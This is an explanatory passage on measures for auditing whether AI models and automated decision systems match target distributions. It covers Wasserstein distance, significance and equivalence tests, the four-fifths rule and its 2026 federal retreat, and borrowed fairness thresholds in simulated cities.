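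The largest ratio is useful to auditors because it limits how far average harm under the model can exceed average harm under the target. If no outcome is more than r times as probable under the model as under the target, average harm under the model is at most r times the target's. For example, if an auditor could show that r was 1.1, average harm could be at most 10% above the target's. This limit holds however bad the worst outcome is, whereas the limit that TV sets grows with the harm from the worst outcome. Differential privacy, a standard way of protecting people whose records are in a database, limits the same ratio. It ensures that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by no more than a set factor.

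The measure also gives trivial outcomes the same weight as serious ones. A chatbot that uses an odd greeting once in 10,000 conversations instead of once in a million has a ratio of 100, the same as one that gives dangerous instructions 100 times too often. An auditor can deal with this by applying the limit only to outcomes that matter. Estimating the largest ratio is harder, because it may well belong to an outcome too rare to appear in any sample. Designers of private databases can prove the limit mathematically because they add the randomness themselves, but an outside auditor who sees only a system's outputs usually can't.

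## Wasserstein distance

The order of the four answers about local crime makes no difference to TV, KL or JSD, which depend only on how much probability each answer has. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the answers are. It is the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where each move costs the amount of probability moved times the distance moved. (Some papers call it the earth mover's distance, after the picture of shovelling one pile of soil into the shape of another.)

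Before calculating it, an auditor has to state a distance d(x, y) between every pair of outcomes, known as the ground distance. If π(x, y) is the amount of probability that a plan moves from x to y, then

W(P, Q) = min over π of Σ π(x, y) d(x, y)

where the minimum is over all plans that turn P into Q exactly. Strictly, this is the first-order version. The second-order version squares the distances, so long moves count for more.

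### The shortcut for ordered answers

When the outcomes lie along a line, there is no need to search through plans. The cumulative share F(a) is the share of people who give answer a or any answer before it. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a test of language models' cultural awareness across time, gives the formula for answers at positions a₁ < a₂ < … < a_K:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(a_j) − F_Q(a_j)| × (a_{j+1} − a_j)

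where j runs from 1 to K − 1. If neighbouring answers are one unit apart, the last factor is always 1, and the distance is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares:

| | Very safe | Up to somewhat safe | Up to not too safe | Sum of gaps from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | |
| Model A | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 + 0 + 0 = 0.20 |
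| Model C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 |

The town has 0.40 of its answers on the safer side of the boundary between "very safe" and "somewhat safe", and Model A has 0.32, so any plan that turns one distribution into the other must move at least 0.08 across that boundary. At least 0.08 must also cross each of the other two boundaries. Moving 0.08 from "very safe" to "not at all safe" takes exactly that much across each of the three boundaries, so no plan can involve less total movement than this one's 0.08 × 3 = 0.24.

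Model A comes first on TV, KL and JSD but last on Wasserstein distance, where Model C comes first despite having an infinite KL.

Many audits divide the Wasserstein distance by the largest distance possible on the scale, which is 3 here. This gives 0.08 for Model A, 0.067 for B and 0.033 for C. Santurkar and colleagues then subtract from 1 to get an "alignment" score, which would be 0.92, 0.93 and 0.97. An uninformed guess of 25% for each answer would score 0.83, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

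### Why opinion researchers use it

Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". As Santurkar and colleagues point out, the two models are equally wrong under TV and KL. TV is 1 and KL is infinite for both. On a four-answer scale with equal steps, their Wasserstein distances from the survey answers are 1 and 3.

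Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, make the same case with a different example, arguing that a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count for less than a shift to "strongly disagree". *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which measures how far prompt changes move models' answers to personality questionnaires, gives this as its reason for not using Jensen-Shannon divergence.

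Wasserstein distance also works on continuous scores without binning them. The three men and three women whose hiring scores differ by 0.1 have a TV of 1 but a Wasserstein distance of 0.1.

Wasserstein distance (W) also limits how much average harm can differ between two distributions. If the harm scores of any two outcomes differ by no more than the ground distance between them, moving probability from one outcome to another changes average harm by at most the probability moved times the distance, so the two averages differ by at most W. The town council's scores for how much help residents need (0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1) never rise by more than 0.4 per step, so the error in average need is at most 0.4 × W. This limit is 0.08 for Model B and 0.04 for Model C, much tighter than the 0.20 and 0.10 that TV gives. For Model A it is 0.096, slightly looser than TV's 0.08.

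### Spacing

The argument about "strongly agree" shows that a long shift should count as worse than a short one, but not how much worse. Equal spacing adds the assumption that moving one resident from one end of the crime scale to the other is exactly as bad as moving three residents by one step each. Model A ranks last only because of this assumption. It moves 8 residents in 100 by three steps each, a total of 24 steps, while Model B moves 20 by one step each, a total of 20.

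Other spacings give other results:

| Distances between neighbouring answers | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | C, B, A |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.10 | C, A, B |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | B, C, A |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.00 | B, A, C |

The second row would suit someone who thinks ceasing to feel "very safe" is a big change. The third would suit a police department that sees "not at all safe" as far worse than the other answers. The last row is extreme, but a less extreme one would not put Model C last, as KL does.

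Model A never ranks best, however the points on the scale are spaced. Model B does worse than Model A only if the first step makes up more than 40% of the scale's length, and Model C does worse than Model A only if the last step makes up more than 80%, so they can't both do worse than Model A. The order of A and B is fragile, because equal spacing already puts the first step at 33%, close to the 40% threshold.

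If one model's cumulative gap is no larger than another's at every boundary, that model does at least as well under any spacing of the categories. Otherwise, an auditor should recalculate with a few defensible spacings and treat the ranking as unsettled if it changes.

If the council trusts its need scores, it has a good reason to use them as the positions of the answers, which makes the steps 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The distances are then 0.08 for Model A and 0.04 for both B and C. These equal the models' errors in average need because each model shifts answers in only one direction.

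Most survey questions have no such scores. Czolgowski and Iyasele compare models' and people's answers to the question "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10, and treat all nine steps as equal. But 52% of the Chinese respondents answered 1, "not at all important", and the step from 1 to 2 is arguably larger than the step from 5 to 6. Czolgowski and Iyasele accept that other measures would lead to different conclusions about which models are biased, and they don't present theirs as the only correct one.

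Equal spacing also makes the result depend on answer options that nobody chooses. On a scale with "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", a shift from "agree" to "disagree" is one step out of three, or 0.33. If the survey adds "neither" in the middle and nobody chooses it, the same shift becomes two steps out of four, or 0.50, while TV, KL and JSD stay the same.

### Answers with no natural order

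A ground distance that counts steps between answers requires the answers to have an order. OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew's polls, assigns a position to every answer except refusals. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) estimates that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are clearly ordered and that the rest are weakly ordered or unordered.

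One example question asks what is better for a woman who wants to become a top executive. The dataset codes the answers as 1 for having children early in her career, 2 for waiting until she is well established, and 3 for not having children at all. The order is defensible, since it runs from early to late to never, but the coding also makes "never" exactly twice as far from "early" as "late" is, which is harder to defend.

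Neutral answers also need a position. If the answers are "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference", the dataset puts the first two at 1 and 2 and "no difference" at 1.5. This placement is sensible, but it has the odd result that when the public is evenly split between the first two answers, a model that always answers "no difference" is as far from the public as one that always answers "men are better".

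It also distorts the scaling. Santurkar and colleagues divide by the number of answers minus one, which is 2 for this question, but the largest possible distance between two distributions on it is 1. As written, their formula would give the worst possible model an alignment of 0.5. Merzlyakova and colleagues divide by the actual range instead.

"Don't know" answers and refusals have no obvious place on the answer scale, so most studies leave them out. *MetaPersona* (2026), which builds simulated survey populations, drops "unsure" answers before it calculates distances. Czolgowski and Iyasele remove "don't know", "no answer" and refusals. Grief-Albert and colleagues drop refusals and rescale the remaining shares so they add up to 1.

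Leaving out "don't know" answers can hide a large error. Suppose 20% of the town's residents say they don't know how safe they are, the other 80% answer in the target proportions, and a model answers in those same proportions but never says "don't know". The model's Wasserstein distance is zero if "don't know" is removed, and 0.20, the same as Model B's, if it is placed in the middle of the scale. But placing it there implies that a resident who doesn't know is halfway between feeling safe and feeling unsafe, which may well be false. Santurkar and colleagues handle this better by leaving refusals out of the distance and comparing the refusal rates of people and models separately.

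Wasserstein distance needs only a ground distance between answers, so the answers don't have to be ordered. An auditor could state how far apart each pair of religions is, for example, and have a computer find the transport plan with the smallest total distance, weighted by the probability moved. But the stated distances are hard to defend. An auditor with no reason to put any two answers closer together than any others can set the distance between every pair to 1. The weighted total is then just the amount of probability moved, so the Wasserstein distance equals TV, as Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*.

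### Rescaling the scores

The absolute difference between two numerical scores can serve as the ground distance, but it depends on the scale, and the same scores can often be expressed on more than one. For example, a probability p can be written as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1.

Suppose two lenders use models that estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. At each lender, men's and women's scores match except for one applicant in ten in each group. At Lender X, the men in that tenth get 0.50 and the women get 0.60. At Lender Y, the men get 0.98 and the women get 0.99. No other applicants at either lender get any of these four scores.

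| | Wasserstein, probabilities | Wasserstein, log-odds | TV, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender X | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| Lender Y | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.10 |

Lender X has the larger gap when the auditor uses probabilities, and Lender Y has the larger gap when the auditor uses log-odds. TV stays the same because converting the scores gives each outcome a new label but leaves its probability alone. KL and JSD stay the same for that reason too. (If the auditor sorts scores into bins, the boundaries have to move with the scores.)

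The choice between probabilities and log-odds depends on the purpose. If a lender loses a fixed sum on each default, a one-percentage-point change in the probability of repayment always changes the expected loss by the same amount, which is a reason to use probabilities. Someone who compares risks by their ratio would prefer log-odds, since raising the probability of repayment from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of default.

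Changing the units of a scale is less serious. Rescaling scores from 0–1 to 0–100 multiplies every Wasserstein distance by 100, so the ranking on a single question stays the same. The units matter when an auditor averages over questions, because longer scales carry more weight. *MetaPersona* uses the raw answer codes and warns readers to compare distances only within a task. *ChronoCulture* divides each distance by the length of the question's scale, which makes averages possible but assumes that opposite ends are equally far apart on every question.

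### Mixed and combined measures

Since surveys contain both ordered and unordered questions, some researchers use a different measure for each. Williams and colleagues did this for 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They used Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale, for the ordered questions and TV for the 18 unordered ones, then averaged the results. The average is coherent because both measures are Wasserstein distances with a maximum of 1. However, it counts any wrong answer to an unordered question as heavily as an answer at the wrong end of an ordered scale. Moving 10% of the probability to a different answer adds 0.10 to the distance on an unordered question, while moving it one step adds 0.033 on a four-answer scale and 0.011 on a ten-point scale.

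*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studies reward models, which score other models' outputs during training. It uses Wasserstein distance for 493 ordered questions from OpinionQA and Jensen-Shannon distance for a second dataset without ordered answers. Elle attributes the choice to the measures' "popularity". Both measures have a maximum of 1 after scaling, but their typical values can differ greatly. Model C, for example, has a Wasserstein distance of 0.033 on OpinionQA and a Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) of 0.239 on the second dataset. Comparing a model's scores across the two datasets would therefore mean little, though ranking models within each dataset still makes sense.

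*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a common scale. It compares two ways of predicting voters' preferences from a language model, one based on its output probabilities and one on its internal activity. For each voter attribute, such as age or gender, it checks which prediction is closer to a real survey, then counts the wins. Both predictions for an attribute are scored with the same measure, so it doesn't matter that Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon distance have different typical sizes. However, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and someone still has to decide whether each attribute is ordered. The paper treats age and income as ordered but education as unordered, although levels of education have a fairly clear order.

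Other researchers apply two measures to every question. When Grief-Albert and colleagues did this, base models beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but only 11 of 21 on total variation distance. Merzlyakova and colleagues also report a composite, the plain average of Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon distance.

When Merzlyakova and colleagues let models answer in their own words, Jensen-Shannon distance made up about two-thirds of the composite, even though it had the same weight as Wasserstein distance. Mistral7B was closer to people on Wasserstein distance (0.249 against 0.272 for Llama8B), but Llama8B was closer on Jensen-Shannon distance (0.475 against 0.508). The composite put Llama8B slightly ahead, 0.373 to 0.379, but a weight of 60% on Wasserstein distance would have put Mistral7B ahead. The Jensen-Shannon distance also includes refusals, which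 the Wasserstein distance leaves out.

An auditor who thinks that any wrong answer is bad, and that a distant one is worse, can build both judgements into the ground distance. Every move could carry a fixed penalty plus one unit per step. With a penalty of 1, Model A's distance from the target is 0.08 × (1 + 3) = 0.32, B's is 0.20 × (1 + 1) = 0.40, and C's is 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20. With no penalty, the order is C, B, A, as before. Model A ranks ahead of B once the penalty exceeds a third of a step, and ahead of C only when it exceeds seven steps, at which point the order is the same as TV's. The auditor still has to choose the penalty, but a police department or a town council could understand and dispute that number.

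## Pass marks and significance tests

Once a council has agreed on a measure, a ground distance and a penalty, it can score each model but still needs a rule for passing or failing it. The simplest rule is a fixed tolerance that the score must not exceed. Some auditors instead use a ratio rule, which requires one group's rate to be at least some fraction of another's. Neither rule accounts for sampling error. With a significance test, the auditor fails a model only if chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. With an equivalence test, the auditor passes a model only if the data rule out a gap larger than a stated tolerance.

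### Fixed tolerances

A tolerance makes sense only for the measure it was set for. With a tolerance of 0.09, only Model A passes on TV, where the three models score 0.08, 0.20 and 0.10. All three pass on Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale, where their scores are 0.08, 0.067 and 0.033.

The best way to choose a tolerance is to start from the harm it should prevent. Suppose the town council can accept an error of 0.05 in its estimate of average need. A TV of 0.05 or less would guarantee an error within that limit, but all three models fail this test. A Wasserstein distance of 0.125 steps or less would give the same guarantee, because the need scores rise by at most 0.4 per step, and Model C passes with 0.10. Tolerances derived this way are safe, but they can fail harmless systems. Model B fails both tests although its actual error is only 0.04.

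Because of sampling error, even a model that matches the town exactly will usually get a positive TV. On the crime question, such a model's average TV would be about 0.09 with 50 answers. If Model A's TV of 0.08 came from 50 answers, it would be slightly below that average. With a tolerance of 0.05, a model that matched the town exactly would usually fail at 50 answers, but at 1,000 answers its average TV would fall to about 0.02.

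This average is a noise baseline, the score a perfect model gets by chance. It depends on the target as well as the number of answers. On the question about alcohol in Pakistan, where 95% of respondents chose the same option, 50 answers from a perfect model would have an average TV of only about 0.03. An auditor who applies the same tolerance to both questions is therefore much stricter on the crime question. Reporting the baseline next to each score would at least let readers see this difference.

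### The four-fifths rule

The best-known ratio rule is the four-fifths rule from American employment guidance. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments, and the Civil Service Commission adopted the guidelines in 1978.

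Suppose 30 men and 30 women apply for jobs, and a hiring tool selects ten men and seven women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the tool fails. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 80% and the tool would have passed. A tool that gave every applicant the same one-in-three chance of selection would fail about half the time with groups this small. With 300 men and 300 women, it would fail about one time in 20.

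The rule can also pass a tool with a large gap in selection rates. If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 800 people. The guidelines address both problems by allowing agencies to disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and to act on a higher one if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

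The verdict also depends on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. A tool that rejects 10% of men and 20% of women passes on selection rates, because it selects women at 89% of the men's rate, even though it rejects women twice as often.

Failing the rule has never been enough to establish unlawful discrimination. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes three steps in a "disparate impact" case, which concerns a practice's effects and requires no proof of intent. The plaintiff first shows that the practice affects groups differently, which is the only step where a ratio helps. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

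In 2026 the federal government began to abandon the guidelines. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Justice Department argued that they had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent.

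The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective July 31. The Labor Department rescinded its own version, effective October 26, according to HR Daily Advisor. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC had not issued the rule by early December.

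The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), so employers can still lose disparate impact cases under Title VII. State and local laws also still apply (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). But the Supreme Court is due to review the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions case, and its decision could affect employment law (Law360, *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*).

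For now, an auditor can still use 0.80 as a pass mark but can no longer count on federal agencies to support it. New York City's hiring audits do not depend on the guidelines, and they publish a similar ratio without a pass mark.

### Significance tests

In a significance test, the auditor starts by assuming that there is no true gap and then works out how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the sample. For shares of answers, the usual choice is the chi-square test. If P is the target and Q is the model's distribution in a sample of n answers, the test statistic is

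χ² = n Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

Suppose Model A gives 50 answers, and their shares happen to equal its true ones. It is 0.08 too low on "very safe" and 0.08 too high on "not at all safe", so χ² is 50 × (0.08²/0.40 + 0.08²/0.10) = 4.0. Model A passes a test at the 5% level, because the critical value for a question with four possible answers is 7.8. A perfect model's χ² would exceed that value only 5% of the time.

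| | χ², 50 answers | χ², 100 answers | Answers needed to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 8.0 | 98 |
| Model B | 11.7 | 23.3 | 34 |
| Model C | 7.5 | 15.0 | 53 |

With 50 answers, only Model B fails, but with 100 answers in the same shares, all three models fail. Each model's distance from the target is the same in both columns on every measure, but the auditor has twice as much evidence that the distance is not zero.

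The sum in the formula is itself a divergence measure, with values of 0.080 for Model A, 0.233 for Model B and 0.150 for Model C. For the test, the auditor multiplies it by n and compares the result with a fixed number, 7.8. The pass mark is therefore, in effect, 7.8/n, which is 0.156 for 50 answers, 0.078 for 100 and 0.0078 for 1,000. With enough answers, any model with an error, however small, will fail. With 20 answers in the same shares, all three models would pass.

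Auditors often summarise the test with a p-value, the probability that a perfect model would do at least as badly as the audited one. Model A's p-value is 0.26 with 50 answers and 0.046 with 100. These p-values are not the probability that Model A is perfect, and they don't measure the size of its error.

A pass on a small sample is weak evidence. If an auditor repeatedly drew samples of 50 answers from Model A, the model would fail the test only a little over a third of the time. A company that wants a pass therefore has a reason to supply as few outputs as it can.

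### Tests of models that stand in for people

To avoid arbitrary choices of measure and pass mark, Hong and colleagues proposed in 2025 that opinion researchers use significance tests in place of raw distances. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, on 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA. For each question, they asked the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as people from the Northeast, and compared its answers with those of real members of that group. They used two tests. The first was a permutation test with a statistic much like the one above, which works as follows:

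1. Calculate the statistic for the real data.
2. Put the people's answers and the model's answers into one pool.
3. Deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger statistic than the real data did.

If people and the model answered alike, the real statistic would be typical of those computed after shuffling the "human" and "model" labels among the answers. The procedure treats both sets of answers as samples, so it also allows for sampling error in the human answers.

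In every group, the permutation test rejected a match on at least 75% of the questions at the 5% level. A perfect model would fail about 5% of them, or 25 questions, so chance can't explain the result. The second test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, uses the largest gap between cumulative shares, and it also showed widespread misalignment. The failure rates stayed high when Hong and colleagues repeated both tests at the stricter 1% level.

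The model did worst on questions where people disagreed most. The permutation test found a mismatch for about 35% of groups on questions where most people gave the same answer, and for nearly all groups on questions where answers were most evenly spread. Hong and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have failed to steer the model towards each group's views, or that its safety training may have kept it from giving certain answers on controversial topics.

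These results are good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo did not reproduce the groups' answers, but they do not establish how far off it was. The share of failed questions is also a poor way to compare groups, because the test has more power for groups with more respondents. The model could be equally far from two groups and still fail more questions for the larger one.

Significance tests also depend on the choice of measure, since every test statistic contains one. For a sample of n answers and an exact target, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level fails a model whose largest cumulative gap exceeds about 1.36/√n. With 100 answers the limit is 0.136. The largest gaps are 0.08 for Model A, 0.20 for Model B and 0.10 for Model C, so only B fails, but all three fail the chi-square test on the same answers. This is partly because the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit assumes continuous scores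 and is too high for four categories. The tests also respond to different errors, because the chi-square test divides each squared error by the target share and so gives extra weight to errors on rare answers such as "not at all safe".

### Equivalence tests

With a significance test, the auditor presumes that the system matches the target until the data show otherwise. With an equivalence test, the auditor instead presumes that the gap between the system and the target is at least as large as a stated tolerance, and the system passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller.

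For a gap between two rates, the auditor can do this with a confidence interval. To test at the 5% level, the auditor calculates a 90% interval for the true gap and passes the system if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the auditor has to rule out a gap that is too large in either direction, with a 5% risk of error on each side.)

Suppose the council cares only about the share of residents who feel "very safe", which is 0.40 in the target, and will accept an error of up to 0.05:

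| Answers | Share "very safe" in the sample | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | Pass | Fail |
| 50 | 0.32 | Pass | Fail |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | Fail | Pass |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | Fail | Fail |

In the first row the sample matches the target exactly, but the interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.51, so the true share could easily be outside the tolerance. In the third row the interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.39, so the true share almost certainly misses the target, but by an amount the council has said it can accept.

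A small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass, which gives a company a reason to supply more outputs. An equivalence test is therefore the better choice when the company has to show that its system is acceptable. A significance test is better when the auditor is making an accusation, because the company should not lose merely because data are scarce. An auditor who doesn't want to presume either way can use both limits of the interval, passing the system if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance, failing it if the interval is entirely outside, and otherwise calling the result inconclusive.

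Drug regulators use equivalence tests for generic medicines. The maker typically has to show that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. An equivalence version of the four-fifths rule would work similarly, but few small employers could pass it. Even an employer that selected exactly one in three men and one in three women would need about 220 applicants of each sex to show that the true ratio of selection rates was at least 0.80.

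An equivalence test still needs a measure and a tolerance. It improves on a fixed tolerance only by taking account of sampling error.

### Why a fair system does not score zero

Noise baselines differ between populations as well as between survey questions. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the differences between populations. It studies how to audit credit, insurance and similar decisions about people in different neighbourhoods.

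Their score compares pairs of people with similar merit, after removing the part of each person's recorded merit that location explains. A pair adds to the score if the person who lives where the protected group is more common gets the bad outcome and the other person does not. A pair counts for more if the two people are more closely matched or their neighbourhoods differ more in the protected group's share of residents. The score is a weighted average over all pairs and lies between 0 and 1.

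Suppose a fair lender rejects each of two equally qualified applicants independently with probability 0.2. The protected group makes up 70% of the first applicant's neighbourhood and 30% of the second's. The chance that the lender rejects only the first applicant is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That result counts as 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so the pair contributes 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064 on average. Rejecting only the second applicant is just as likely, but it counts as zero rather than as a negative number, so it can't cancel the first result. Over many such pairs, the fair lender gets a positive score.

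That score depends on who lives where, which people the auditor treats as comparable, and how often a fair lender would turn each of them down. All of these vary from city to city.

### A borrowed threshold

Nobody knows for certain whether a real lender is fair, so Jafta and colleagues built artificial cities and chose whether each one was fair. Each had 800 residents, with the protected group concentrated in some areas. In one set of fair cities, only merit affected people's chances of a bad outcome. In a second fair set, bad outcomes also clustered in certain areas for reasons unrelated to the protected group, such as a weak local labour market. A third set had the same clustering plus real unfairness, so that a person in an area made up entirely of the protected group had about 3.5 times the odds of a bad outcome as an equally deserving person in an area with none of it.

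To imitate a regulator who publishes a single number, they used 2,000 simulated cities to set a threshold that 5% of fair cities without clustering would exceed. They then applied it to about 500 cities of each kind with clustering. For comparison, they also gave each city its own threshold. They fitted a model of a fair system to the city's outcomes, used it to generate 499 new sets of outcomes for the same residents, and scored each set. They flagged the city if its original score was in about the top 5%.

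The audit had two versions. In the first, the auditor knew each person's true merit and the true make-up of each area. In the second, the auditor had to estimate both from individual records, as a real auditor would.

| | Fair cities flagged, borrowed threshold | Fair cities flagged, own threshold | Unfair cities flagged, borrowed threshold | Unfair cities flagged, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
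| Merit and areas known | 21.0% | 6.2% | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Merit and areas estimated | 9.2% | 3.4% | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold flagged up to four times as many fair cities as it should have. Clustering barely changed the average fair score, which rose from 0.0424 to 0.0439, but it made scores vary much more between fair cities. In some cities the clusters of bad outcomes happened to overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods, which raised the score. Differences between cities accounted for 8% of the variance in fair scores without clustering and 67% with it.

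The audit missed more unfair cities when each city had its own threshold. Jafta and colleagues emphasise the realistic version, where detection fell only from 27.4% to 22.4%. When the auditor knew merit and areas exactly, it fell by almost 25 percentage points. But the borrowed threshold caught those extra cities partly because it flagged too many cities, both fair and unfair. If half of all cities were unfair, about 75% of the cities it flagged in the realistic version would be unfair, compared with 87% of those flagged using cities' own thresholds. Jafta and colleagues treat a pass as weak evidence of fairness because the realistic audit missed almost four in five unfair cities.

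The simulation is a severe test of a borrowed threshold, because the threshold came from cities with no clustering. A regulator who had set the threshold using cities with similar clustering would have flagged about 5% of fair cities on average. Even then, the wrongly flagged cities would mainly have been those whose geography gives them a high score even when they are fair.

Larger samples would not solve the problem. With the merit and areas known, the borrowed threshold flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 21.0% with 800 and 17.8% with 1,600. Chance variation within each city halved over that range, but the differences between cities hardly shrank, because sampling more residents does not remove an unlucky overlap between two areas of a city.

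A city's own threshold is only as reliable as the auditor's model of a fair system, which has to specify how much geographical variation in outcomes is legitimate. When the model allowed none and assumed that only merit mattered, the audit flagged 15.9% of fair cities. When the model allowed very fine variation, the audit treated much of the real unfairness as legitimate. It caught 46.6% of unfair cities at one setting, but 14.6% at a setting that allowed finer variation.

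Sample size affects this choice too. Under the merit-only model, the share of fair cities flagged rose from 11.0% with 400 residents to 21.4% with 1,600. The model of fairness was slightly wrong, and with more data the test was more likely to detect that error and flag a fair city because of it, which is the usual weakness of significance tests.

### Two cities

Jafta and colleagues picked two of their simulated cities to show how a borrowed threshold can lead to the wrong verdict on both. They had built City A to be fair and City B to be unfair.

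| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with borrowed threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Average score if the system were fair | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| p-value | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| Verdict with own threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |

City A's score is above the borrowed threshold but close to what a fair system would get there. City B's score is lower, but a fair system in City B would rarely score as high. Any single threshold low enough to flag City B would therefore flag City A as well.

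The two cities are not typical, and City B's verdict depends on the model of fairness. If the regulator had accepted finer geographical variation as legitimate, City B's fair average would have risen towards its actual score, and the audit might have cleared it.

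## How far the measures can disagree

On the question about local crime, each of the three models comes last on at least one measure:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A, C, B |
| KL(target, model) | 0.030 | 0.124 | infinite | A, B, C |
| JSD, natural log | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.040 | A, B, C |
| Wasserstein, equal steps | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | C, B, A |

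TV ranks Model B last because B moves the most probability. Wasserstein distance ranks Model A last because A moves 0.08 of its probability three steps. If A had moved that probability only one step, its Wasserstein distance would have been 0.08 instead of 0.24, the lowest of the three models.

KL ranks Model C last because C never answers "not at all safe". If C had instead shifted 0.10 of its probability from "very safe" to "somewhat safe", it would still give all four answers. Its TV and Wasserstein distances would both stay at 0.10, but its KL would fall from infinity to 0.029, slightly below Model A's.

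KL also depends on how concentrated an excess is. The two chatbots that recommend plumbers both have a TV of 0.5, but KL(model, target) is 1.08 for the one that favours a single plumber and 0.69 for the one that favours five equally.

### From KL to TV

A low KL guarantees a low TV. Pinsker's inequality, one of many bounds that Gibbs and Su collected for ten common measures, is

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q) / 2)

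with KL in natural logs. According to Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, Pinsker proved a weaker version in 1960, and three other mathematicians independently strengthened it later that decade.

The proof starts from the event with the largest gap, which for Model B is "very safe". If the auditor merges the other three answers into one, TV stays at 0.20 and KL falls from 0.124 to 0.105. Merging answers can never raise KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for questions with two answers. Suppose the target gives the first answer with probability p and the model gives it with probability q. The difference KL − 2(p − q)² is zero when q = p, and its slope as q changes is

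(q − p) × (1 / (q(1 − q)) − 4)

Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore never falls as q moves away from p in either direction, so it is never negative.

A KL of at most 0.005 guarantees a TV of at most 0.05. The inequality can also show that both measures rank two models the same way. Model B has a TV of 0.20, so its KL is at least 2 × 0.20² = 0.08. Model A has a KL of 0.030, so its TV is at most 0.123. A is therefore lower than B on both measures. In general, if one model's KL is less than twice the square of another's TV, the first model ranks ahead on both.

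Pinsker's inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2, because the limit on TV is then 1 or more. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for such cases:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P, Q)))

This upper limit on TV is below 1 whenever KL is finite, but it is already 0.93 at a KL of 2. The KL values of about 2 to 16 in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* are therefore compatible with almost any TV.

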